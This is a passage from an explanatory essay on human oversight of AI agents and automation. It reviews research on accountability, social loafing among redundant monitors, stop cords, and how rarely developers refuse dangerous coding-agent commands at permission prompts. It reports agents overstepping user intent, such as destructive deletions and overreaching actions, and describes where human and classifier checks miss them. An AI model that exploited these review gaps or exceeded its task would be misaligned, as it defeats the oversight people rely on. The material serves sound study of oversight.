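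This result is weaker evidence than it seems that responsibility has no effect. The true difference between the third group and the basic group could plausibly range from about four fewer pages to eight more, which includes a benefit as large as the warning's. Kupfer and colleagues also point out that people in experiments expect the researchers to evaluate them, so the basic group may already have felt accountable. Every group picked more than four of the five best applicants on average, so the task was too easy to show whether more checking led to better choices.

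Accountability can also change behaviour without making people more sceptical of the machine. Wilkins had 40 people play a game in which they shared resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview about their decisions, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that those who expected to justify their strategy took more time and shared more with their AI partner. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect accountability would have at work, where few people believe that nobody is keeping a record of what they do.

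Wilkins found no research on how long such effects last, which matters when someone holds the role for years. A newer experiment, registered as *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, is testing whether accountability for an AI tool's errors changes how much people rely on its forecasts. It began in October 2025 and is due to run until December 2027.

### Answering for the result or for the way one decided

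Suppose a designated person approves an agent's change to a database without reading it, and nothing goes wrong. If they are accountable only for outcomes, they have done their job, but accountability for how they decided would require them to explain why they approved a change they had not read.

The difference between judging people on outcomes and judging them on how they decide is greatest when faults are rare. If 10 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, someone who approves all 1,000 gets a good outcome 99% of the time. An organisation that looks only at outcomes would have no reason to question this person until one of the 10 did visible damage, and by then the habit of approving everything would be well established. Looking at how they decided could reveal the problem at any time.

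Kupfer and colleagues cite two studies from the 1990s in which people performed better when they were held accountable for their decision process, but not when they were held accountable for the outcome. They offer this as a possible reason why their own message about responsibility failed. This explanation doesn't fit very well, because the message also warned people that they would have to explain their reasoning.

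It also doesn't fit the 2000 flight experiment, in which being held accountable for accuracy helped even though accuracy is a kind of outcome. The task may explain this. In Skitka's earlier experiments, the correct answer was always on the screen, so a student could be accurate just by looking. Being accountable for accuracy was therefore nearly the same as being accountable for checking. But a person overseeing an AI agent may check carefully and still miss a fault, or not check and have nothing go wrong.

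Wilkins describes a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found that accountability usually improves judgement most when people learn about it before they decide and don't know the views of the people they must answer to. Earlier research by Tetlock found that accountable people gave less weight to whatever information they received first. Accountability could therefore help people judge AI agents' proposals, which they usually see first.

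Employees usually know what the person they answer to thinks. If a manager wants the product released this week, the designated person can justify approving it more easily than stopping it, so accountability to that manager could make them stop the system less often. They would find it harder to guess what would please an independent reviewer who checked some of their approvals and some of their decisions to stop.

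People asked to account for their process may learn to produce the record instead of doing the checking. They can tick a box marked "I have reviewed this output" in a second, but a question about which figure they compared with which source is harder to answer without having looked.

### Feeling responsible when the machine does most of the work

Even a person who has accepted the role may feel less responsible as the system gets better. Douer and Meyer measured this with an inspection task in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). Sixty students saw rectangles of different heights and decided whether each represented a sound or a defective product. Defective ones tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped. An aid also classified each product by showing a red or green square.

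Douer and Meyer define a person's causal responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about their choices that remains once we know what the aid advised:

responsibility = uncertainty about the choice, given the advice / uncertainty about the choice

The responsibility measure uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty from information theory. A person's responsibility is 1 if their choices have nothing to do with the advice, and 0 if the advice completely determines them. For example, if the person and the aid each reject half of the items and agree on 90% of them, the person's responsibility is about 0.47. If they agree on 99%, it is 0.08. The score measures influence, not blame, and a careful person who independently reaches the same answers as an excellent aid will also score low.

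Half the students had an easy version of the task and half had a hard one. All of them used both a weak aid and a strong one. The table compares the students' actual responsibility with what it would have been if they had optimally combined their own judgement with the aid's advice.

| Student's own ability | Aid | Best possible use of the aid | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | 69% | 77% |
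| Low | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| High | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| High | Strong | 47% | 60% |

Students contributed less with the strong aid and were aware of it. Those with the hard task rated their contribution at 2.5 out of 7 with the strong aid and 4.3 with the weak one. They still contributed far more than they should have, because they overestimated their ability. They would have done better by following the strong aid every time.

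A good system therefore leaves the designated person with little to add on ordinary cases, and naming them doesn't change that. Douer and Meyer's model predicts an exception when the person and the machine have different priorities. If the strong aid were set to miss almost no defects, and so flagged 65% of the sound products, a low-ability student's responsibility would rise from 12% to 73% with the best possible use of the aid. Someone overseeing an AI agent may likewise contribute most by knowing what the organisation cares about, even if the agent is the better programmer.

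The way an interface presents a decision can also make people feel less responsible. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched a simulated delivery drone and had up to seven seconds to respond to each of ten emergencies. The screen always listed six actions, but an AI system left either all six available or only four, two or one. People could also reject them all. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did.

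People with only one choice felt less responsible, less knowledgeable and less able to affect the result than people with more choices. People with two, four and six choices felt about equally responsible. The people with one choice made better decisions in the earlier emergencies, because the AI always left a correct action available.

A permission prompt that offers only "approve" or "refuse" is much like the one-action condition, but refusing has a different effect. In the experiment, rejecting every action could not save the drone, and people did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Refusing a permission prompt usually prevents the action, so people may feel more responsible for their answer. Faas and colleagues also measured feelings rather than vigilance, and their participants had no real drone to lose.

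There are still reasons to care whether people feel responsible. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) notes that people who feel less responsible for an outcome are often more willing to tolerate harm. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Mary Cummings warns that computer systems could erode accountability by weakening users' sense of responsibility.

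### How suspicious someone has to be before they stop

A simple model shows which parts of the decision to stop a system can change when one person is named as answerable. Let *p* be the probability the person assigns to the output being wrong. Let *C* be their personal loss from a needless stop, such as delay or embarrassment, and let *H* be their personal loss from a missed harm if others trace it to them. (An earlier formula used *H* for the catch rate, which is unrelated.) Let *q* be the probability that others trace the missed harm to them.

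If the person stops, they pay *C* when the output was fine, so their expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If they let it through, their expected cost is *pqH*. Stopping is cheaper for them when *pqH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *qH*).

Apart from *q*, this is the standard rule for setting a criterion in signal detection theory, and Douer and Meyer used it to design their points system. Students scored two points fewer for rejecting a sound product than for a correct answer, and three points fewer for accepting a defective one. To score the most points, a student should have rejected any product that was at least 2 / (2 + 3), or 40%, likely to be defective.

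The next table uses invented costs.

| Situation | *C* | *H* | *q* | Stops if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of many people involved, harm rarely traced | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 53% |
| Designated person, harm always traced | 1 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Designated person, needless stops cost five times as much | 5 | 9 | 1 | 36% |

Naming someone raises *q*, and the effect can be large. A person who thinks there is a 30% chance that something is wrong would let the work through in the first situation and stop it in the second. Naming also corrects an imbalance. Everyone can see who stopped the work, so that person would be blamed for a needless stop even without being named, whereas no one in particular may be blamed for a fault that several people missed.

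Naming a person as responsible does not lower *C*. In the third situation, the same 30% suspicion is no longer enough for that person to stop the system, even though they are fully accountable for any harm.

It also doesn't correct *p*. If the evidence justifies a 30% suspicion but automation bias has lowered the person's estimate to 5%, they will let the output through in all three situations. Grigorev was alone at the keyboard and had the most to lose, so his *q* was as high as it could be, but he let the destroy command run because he thought it was right. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* describes research in which people relied more over time on AI that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. Their *p* would fall further the longer they did the job.

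Accountability could still raise *p* indirectly, by making people look harder. Suppose a check always reveals a fault if there is one, and the person expects a share *r* of outputs to be faulty. Checking is then worth up to *rqH* to them. If they expect one fault in a hundred and *H* is 9, that is 0.009 when *q* is 0.1 and 0.09 when *q* is 1. Naming them makes a check ten times as valuable, but it is still worth less than a tenth as much as avoiding one needless stop. Someone who has to make hundreds of checks a day might well skip most of them.

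Convincing the person that faults are more common raises *r*, which increases the value of checking as much as raising *q* by the same proportion would. This may be why Kupfer's students opened more pages when warned about errors but not when told they were responsible. They faced no real penalty for a bad choice, so the message about responsibility could hardly have raised *qH* much.

In the model, accountability can also lead to too many or too few stops, because *H* is only the designated person's own loss, which can include a job or a reputation but not much more. If the total damage from a missed harm is 99 times that from a needless stop, the best threshold is a 1% chance of harm, and a person who stops the system only at 10% does so too rarely. If the possible harm is minor but the person could be fired for it, they will stop the system too often.

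People do not really calculate like this, and many faults get through before anyone has estimated *p*. The model is useful mainly for working out what a proposed remedy is supposed to change.

### The moral crumple zone

The blame a person can expect depends partly on the machine's role. MIT IDE's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reports that people held a biased decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed to the decision. They did so to about the same extent when a human adviser had contributed. This lowers *H* for anyone who follows bad advice. But in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, people thought the supervisor of a supervised AI system deserved more punishment than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. People therefore seem to blame someone more for being put in charge of a system, whether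 or not that person can control it.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the name "moral crumple zone" to a person who takes the blame for an automated system's behaviour despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. As EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, presents Elish's comparison, the human operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame. This can happen by accident or by design. Elish developed the idea from several well-known accidents and the news coverage of them.

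An experiment on partly automated cars supports this. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave 250 people one of five short stories. In each, a car had driven itself without trouble for a long time, suddenly prompted the driver to take over, and crashed when the driver failed to. Depending on the story, the driver had been paying attention, reading, choosing a podcast or daydreaming.

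People understood that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they still blamed distracted drivers about 10 points more than attentive ones on a 100-point scale. They rated the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. It made no reliable difference whether the driver had chosen to do something else or had let their mind wander, which is hard to avoid during a long, uneventful watch.

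Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, found a different pattern in three studies with 628 people. Whoever had broken a norm received more blame, and this was equally true of humans and machines. The more people blamed one, the less they blamed the other. So people do not seem to single out the human just for being human.

The two findings are compatible if people think a driver should always be ready to take over. A driver who isn't ready has then broken a norm, even if hardly anyone could have met it. Appointing a designated person creates the same kind of norm. Once an organisation has written down that a named employee will review every action an agent takes, that employee is at fault for any action they didn't review, including those that went by too fast to read.

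Defenders of clear responsibility can reasonably reply that the alternative may be worse. When a system harms someone, the victim needs a person or organisation that can correct the decision, pay compensation and explain what happened. The philosopher John Danaher argues that robots lack the mental capacities needed to be suitable targets for blame, and that people are generally dissatisfied with blaming something so unlike a human. Sven Nyholm argues that responsibility belongs to the humans who set an automated system's goals and supervise it, according to *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*. And if nobody expects to answer for a missed fault, *q* is close to zero, so even someone fairly sure that something is wrong has little selfish reason to stop the system.

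The need for redress is a strong reason to make somebody answerable, but a weaker reason to choose the employee at the screen. A patient with a wrongly denied claim needs the denial reversed and the bill paid, and an insurer can do both more easily than one of its doctors can. The argument that being answerable motivates people to take care applies to the employee only as far as they could have acted differently. Faas and colleagues explain that philosophers usually consider a person responsible only if they understood the situation and had some causal influence on the result. Grigorev read the command before it ran and could have refused it, so holding him responsible might make him, or someone like him, more careful next time. Anyone watching the PocketOS deletion would have had almost no chance to stop it, and blaming them might leave the company with less reason to add a confirmation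 step.

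## Is one named person better than two?

When a missed fault would be serious, organisations often have a second person check. A colleague may notice what the designated person overlooked, and can take over when that person is tired or away. The case for naming only one person is that two people can each leave the checking to the other, while someone working alone knows they must check and act themselves.

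Psychologists call it social loafing when people put in less effort because someone else shares the task. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) cites the explanation that how hard people work at a shared task depends on how much they think their effort affects the result. One diligent person can usually check an automated output completely, so when two people share the job, both may see a second check as pointless. But working with someone else can also make people try harder, for example to make up for a weak partner.

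### How much two people should catch

Suppose one person catches 80% of faults. If a second person is equally good and they work independently, both miss a fault 20% × 20% = 4% of the time, so together they catch 96%. If sharing the task makes both less careful and each catches only 60%, the pair catches 84%. If each catches 50%, the pair catches 75%, which is worse than one careful person. The pair matches one careful person when each catches about 55%.

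These figures overstate the benefit of a second person if both people tend to miss the same faults, as colleagues with the same training and the same screen probably do. The last column of the table assumes that 10% of the faults are invisible to both people.

| Each person's catch rate | Pair, no shared blind spots | Pair, neither can see 10% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 89% |
| 60% | 84% | 80% |
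| 50% | 75% | 72% |

With these blind spots, two people who each slip to 60% do no better than one person at 80%.

Absences reduce the catch rate less for a pair than for one person working alone. If the person working alone is away a tenth of the time and the system carries on regardless, their catch rate falls from 80% to 72%. Two people who each catch 60% when present, and are each away a tenth of the time, still catch 79% together if their misses are independent.

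Adding people eventually makes a crew perform worse if each newcomer makes everyone less careful. Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation by Scott Sagan, who wrote about security forces at nuclear sites. He found that if each extra person makes everyone about 15% less reliable, crews of two or three beat one person, but larger crews can do worse. The pattern is similar if one person alone catches 80% of problems and each addition lowers everyone's individual rate by 15 percentage points. Two or three people together then catch about 88%, four catch 82% and five catch 67%.

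### Two people watching the same automation

Skitka's experiment on training also compared 48 students working alone with 48 two-person crews and found no reliable difference in omission or commission errors. Teaching students about automation bias cut commission errors by about a third, so it helped more than adding a second person.

Both crew members had to watch for events, but only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to do. On average, students and crews missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not announce. If two people each missed that many independently, both would miss only about 0.6 of the six. With 48 crews, the experiment would probably have detected an improvement that large. But Skitka didn't measure how much each person checked, so we can't tell whether the crews loafed or the co-pilots were just busy with the multiplication.

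Cymek and colleagues measured checking directly by having 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. While doing mental arithmetic and changing coolant, participants supervised an automated system that diagnosed each reaction chamber's state. They could check a diagnosis by clicking on two readings, and had five seconds to start before the next chamber came up. Half believed that the person at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the pair's joint result counted.

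| | Average number of the 144 diagnoses fully checked |
|---|---|
| People working alone | 112.28 |
| People who believed they shared the task | 84.56 |
| Pairs, counting a check by either person | 125.00 |

These results are close to the example in which sharing cuts each person's checking rate from 80% to 60%. People working alone checked 78% of the diagnoses, people sharing the task checked 59%, and pairs together covered 87%. Pairs made about 57 more checks than one person working alone, but covered only about 13 more diagnoses. The difference in coverage was not statistically reliable, though an experiment this small could easily have missed a real one.

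The pairs were ahead mainly in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone gradually checked slightly more, while people sharing the task checked slightly less. Those who shared didn't report feeling less motivated or less liable for the result, so asking them would not have revealed the drop in checking.

The automation never failed in that experiment, so it measured only how often people checked. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) included failures. People who shared the task found 25% fewer of them than people working alone, and even their combined results were no better than one person's. But when people sharing the task expected individual feedback afterwards, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pairs did better than one person. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel's earlier *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013)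 also found that expecting individual feedback reduced loafing.

This weakens the argument for naming only one person. People seem to loaf largely because nobody will know who did the checking, and an organisation can fix that without removing the colleague. If two people each answer for their own checks, each can expect others to trace a fault they missed back to them. The same probably applies when one of the two checkers is automated, since Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) expect people to loaf alongside a robot when nobody can attribute the result to either the person or the robot (*Lean back or lean in?*).

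### Checking one after the other

Two people can also check in turn, as when two radiologists read the same mammogram. The best evidence for a second person comes from this arrangement. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked 60 people to search 320 images for the letter E, hidden in visual noise like that of a mammogram. A tenth of the images contained one. Some people worked alone. Others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair, and neither inspector saw the other's marks.

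Pairs found 70.9% of the targets, compared with 39.8% for people working alone. Two people working independently, each finding 39.8%, would together find about 64%, so the pairs showed no sign of loafing. Members of pairs also searched each image for about as long as people working alone. Pairs raised more false alarms, but only 3.0 across the 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

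In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks they thought the first inspectors had made. Cymek had scripted these marks to be perfect for the first three-quarters of the images and then stop, as if the partner had grown tired. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors, who knew that someone would see their work. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, not reliably different from the second inspectors. Once the marks stopped, pairs found 67% of the targets and people working alone found 36%.

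Loafing was worse in a 2022 study by Cymek and Manzey, which Cymek summarises. Participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Those who checked second and could see a reliable partner's verdicts did much less checking than people working alone, but those who couldn't see the verdicts did not cut back. In both versions, pairs still found more defects than people working alone.

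The competing tasks may explain why people loafed in the chemical plants but hardly at all in the image search. Cymek suggests that people with a heavy workload are more tempted to leave a shared task to someone else. The difficulty of the search may matter too. People who know that a target is easy to miss have good reason to think a second look is worthwhile. They have less reason to think so when the task is reading two gauges, which takes no special skill. If so, a second person is most useful where one careful person would still miss a lot.

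In practice, double-checking gives less consistent results. Cymek reports that some studies of mammography found a small advantage for two readers, some found none, and one found that the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers detected. In interviews, hospital staff described people skipping the second check of a drug dose under time pressure or deferring to a senior colleague. Hiding the first person's answer from the second would prevent some of this deference. Two people approving an AI agent's actions could work the same way, as long as the agent waits for both answers.

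### Two approvals or many people who may stop

An organisation can require two people to approve an action before it goes ahead, as the EU does for some biometric matches, or it can let anyone who sees a problem stop the work. One objection is enough to stop it under either rule. But if an approver doesn't respond, the action waits under the first rule, whereas under the second the work continues unless someone stops it.

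Requiring two approvals also increases needless stops. If each person wrongly refuses 3% of sound outputs, independently of the other, the pair refuses nearly 6%. An organisation could avoid this by requiring both people to agree before stopping an output, but then two people who each catch 80% of faults would stop only 64% of them.

When anyone may stop the work, many people could notice a fault, but none has the specific job of looking for it. Each may also assume that someone else will speak up, which psychologists call the bystander effect. Car factories and hazardous industries have long used this arrangement, although their workers mostly stop their own or one another's work, not an automated system's decisions.

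### Stop cords in car factories

Pulling Toyota's stop cord, known as the andon cord, usually calls for help before it stops the line. According to Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026), a worker who can't complete a step properly signals to a team leader, who comes over while the line keeps moving. The line stops only if they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches a fixed position. Toyota UK says another pull restarts the line once they have solved it.

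Workers at Toyota's Kentucky plant pulled the cord about 5,000 times a day while building 2,000 vehicles, according to the manufacturing blog Gemba Academy, which took the figure from the plant's virtual tour. If every pull had stopped production for ten seconds, the stops would have totaled nearly 14 hours a day, so most pulls probably didn't stop production.

The worker can pull the cord on suspicion alone, and a second person then helps decide whether the suspicion justifies a stop. In the earlier model, a person whose missed faults are rarely traced to them had to be 53% sure that something was wrong before stopping the system. If a needless stop were a tenth as bad for that person, the threshold would fall to 10%, the same as for a designated person to whom the harm is always traced. Reducing the consequences of a needless stop for the person who makes it can therefore lower the threshold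 as much as making someone answerable, and it works for everyone on the line at once.

But frequent stops can take up much of a shift. Psych Safety's *Individual Involvement and Intervention in Quality Improvement Programmes* summarises a practitioner article about a car body shop launching a new model in 1985. On one day, the line stopped 51 times in an eight-hour shift, for an average of 4.5 minutes each time. If the stops didn't overlap, the line was stopped for almost half the shift. The article describes rare use of the cord as a warning sign and most often attributes it to managers who don't follow up. But it reports that specific savings were hard to attribute to the system, and it doesn't give the number of needless stops.

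Workers elsewhere describe pressure to keep the line running. The consultant who writes Lean Blog read about 60 anonymous reviews by employees of three Ford plants, and several mentioned this pressure. The sample is small and unsystematic, and it comes from the kind of site where people go to complain. According to a more specific account from a truck plant that belonged to the Toyota group, team leaders were so busy covering for missing workers that they were seldom free to help anyone. Workers who pull a cord and get no response have less reason to pull it next time.

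### How often workers stop unsafe work

In the oil, gas and chemical industries, the equivalent of the cord is a stop-work policy. *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (Sallman and Engler, 2022), a guide from the United Steelworkers union, defines stop-work authority as workers' right to stop unsafe work until someone has investigated the potential hazard and dealt with it.

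Workers often don't intervene when they see something unsafe. *Study: Employees intervene in only 2 of 5 observed unsafe acts* (Ragain, Ragain and colleagues, 2011) surveyed more than 2,600 employees, two-thirds of them in oil and gas services, across 14 countries. On average, they saw three unsafe acts a week and intervened in 39% of them.

When people held back, 25% said it was because the other person would become angry or defensive, and 19% because intervening would make no difference. They had some grounds for both worries. They reported that the other person reacted defensively to 27% of interventions and angrily to 16%, and that one intervention in five failed to change the behaviour even at the time. Overall, they immediately stopped about a third of the unsafe acts they saw.

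People may exaggerate how often they step in, so the true figure could be lower than 39%. But several people can see the same unsafe act. If three people saw it and each independently had a 39% chance of stepping in, someone would do so 77% of the time. The bystander effect, which the magazine Safety+Health gives as a reason workers stay silent, would reduce that figure, but we can't tell from the survey by how much. Employees stepped in on 62% of the acts they also recorded in their company's safety programme. Having to record an act may prompt people to step in, or they may just record the more serious cases.

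*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes a workplace where stopping was routine. During a three-month study of a water company, one of the researchers rode along with six repair crews. Workers assigned to a job alone handed all or part of it to another crew almost half the time. Sometimes the job needed different tools or more people, for example, or would outlast their shift. They didn't have to justify the decision, and nobody treated it as unusual.

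By contrast, the researcher saw only one stop prompted by a checklist, when a crew found that its job was inside a rail corridor and nobody had arranged the required rail observer. Crews thought some other checklist items were impossible to meet, but they carried on because the next crew would face the same conditions. They also tended to continue when the job was urgent and no replacement crew was free.

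Most of these handovers were about getting the job done well, so they don't show how often crews would refuse dangerous work. They suggest that a colleague can make a stop more likely just by being available to finish the job, even without checking anything. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, also found that stopping depends on circumstances as well as on a worker's willingness. The title, which comes from focus groups in the liquefied petroleum gas industry, describes the problem for workers who have nobody to hand the job to.

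## Do people stop AI agents when they should?

Developers supervising coding agents refuse very few commands, and in recent experiments people approved many that they should have refused. Developers seem better placed to stop the work than a repair crew with nobody to take over its job, because they can refuse a command with one keystroke and the agent usually waits for the answer.

### What a permission prompt shows

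A coding agent consists of a language model and a program that carries out the model's requests. The model outputs requests to read a file, edit one or run a shell command, which is a typed instruction to the computer's operating system. The program checks each request against its rules, then runs it, blocks it or shows the user a permission prompt. A session can involve hundreds of requests, and products differ in how many they pass on to the user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents and found that three prompted the user before changing a file in the user's project.

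The prompt usually shows the command but not what it will do to the user's files. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asks OpenAI's agent Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex then asks for approval to run a dense line of code that checks whether the file exists, replaces the word and searches the file for both words. One option is to approve it and not be asked about that kind of command again. An experienced developer could work out what the line does, but a shorter command can be harder to judge, because a request to run a program called "setup.py" doesn't show what is in the program.

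### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of whether people catch a bad command at a permission prompt. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

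Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic ran the same commands through its classifier, an automated check that judges an agent's actions in place of the user, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. The rest of this table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
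|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a human check to the classifier would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

The testers refused 5% of the 116 commands the classifier allowed (about 6), compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same things. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. A second check adds more when it draws on different information. For example, a developer might know which of two similarly named databases holds the live data.

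Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, since about 83% of the testers who saw the command early approved it too. They may have brought a habit of approving from their ordinary work, where dangerous commands are rare and so easier to miss.

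The testers had little reason to care what the command did, because the code was not theirs, a mistake could not destroy their own work, and nobody had named them as responsible for the agent's actions. In the earlier model of when people stop, their personal loss from a missed harm was close to zero. A designated person protecting a live database might well catch more, but the catch rate would have to more than triple to reach 50%. Dangerous commands in real work may also be harder to recognise than ones chosen to be clearly dangerous.

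Anthropic was also making the case for a product change, as the article announces that the classifier will replace most permission prompts by default for many Claude Code users. The article doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so we can't tell whether they were bad at recognising danger or just reluctant to refuse commands.

The classifier did somewhat worse in an earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic employees had refused some of the 52 actions, so people working on their own projects do catch some of them. Both articles advise against leaving high-stakes changes to infrastructure to the classifier alone. That advice works only if the person reviews more carefully than most of the testers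 did.

### When people catch more

People did much better in an experiment with more frequent faults and plainer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 approved or refused each of 18 actions, which the prompts described in everyday language. Seven actions went beyond the task, for example by reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

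On average, this group refused 59.6% of the seven and 5.9% of the actions that the task required. In signal detection terms, their d′ was roughly 1.8 and their criterion about 0.7, so they could tell the two kinds apart fairly well and were only moderately strict. They took about eight seconds per decision.

The gap between 59.6% and 13.6% may reflect how often Yan's participants saw faults rather than better judgment. More than a third of the actions they saw were faulty, and people who see faults that often demand less evidence before refusing. With the same ability to tell good actions from bad, but refusing only one harmless action in 200, they would have caught about 22% of the faulty ones. The everyday language and the short session may also have helped.

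The label "faulty" is also debatable for some of these actions. One was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome and 30 of the 34 participants approved. Participants refused the other six actions about 68% of the time.

Prompting people less often did not help. In a second group, a model let eight of the required actions through and asked people only about the other ten, and they refused 53.9% of the faulty ones. A third group set their own rules in advance, mostly choosing to be asked each time, but approved two-thirds of the faulty actions they were asked about. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how many faults someone catches.

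A person reviewing finished work has more time than someone responding to a prompt, but still has to decide what to check. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 undetected faults, or 39%.

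In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required checks, but in only 40 did they examine a risk specific to the task. In 23 cases they made only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own work. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Testing it on a cancelled charge did not reveal the fault, but testing it on a charge followed by an equal refund would have.

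Participants produced evidence of the fault in 35 cases, but in five of these they didn't realise what it meant. In 79% of the misses for which participants rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation would therefore learn little by asking the designated person whether they are satisfied with the code.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience of using agents made no detectable difference. Participants also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after seeing how their first solutions had done. They did not check more often in the later tasks, but their checks were better aimed. They may have learned from the feedback or just from practice.

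An obvious failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the agent's previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly since the failure. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, a single success is enough to undo much of the caution that follows a failure, which would be unusually fast for learned carelessness.

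### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts (it earlier reported 93%). But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval before starting work, so they seem quite willing to disagree with it at that stage.

Effort probably explains part of the difference. Rejecting a plan is easy because the agent hasn't written anything yet, and accepting a bad one can mean hours of repairs. Refusing a command saves less work and interrupts a job already under way. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched an agent in real time. They put their effort into planning, partly to reduce the code they would have to review and fix later.

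A plan is also easier to judge than a command because it describes in ordinary language what the agent would do. A command is one small step, and its purpose may be unclear. There are far fewer plans than commands, so a developer can spend several minutes on each.

A developer who rejects a plan hasn't necessarily found a fault in it, however. The developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they went back and forth with the agent, questioning its choices and adding details until the plan suited them, so some of the 39% are probably requests for another draft. When they reviewed the result, several developers also treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. An agent can depart from its plan, so reading the plan carefully may make them too confident in the result.

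We can't calculate from either figure what share of faulty commands or plans people caught, because nobody knows how many were faulty. To measure how well people review plans, someone would have to plant faulty plans among sound ones, as Anthropic did with a command.

The 97% also excludes every action that the agent took without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. Across all users, 62% had either bypassed permission prompts or told the agent not to ask again about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. These users still have the authority to stop the agent, but it no longer pauses for approval before those actions,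 when refusing would have been easiest.

### What developers say they do

Developers describe themselves as more careful than the tests suggest. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default (they could choose several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time.

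One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. A third said they stopped reviewing almost entirely when a delivery was due in three hours.

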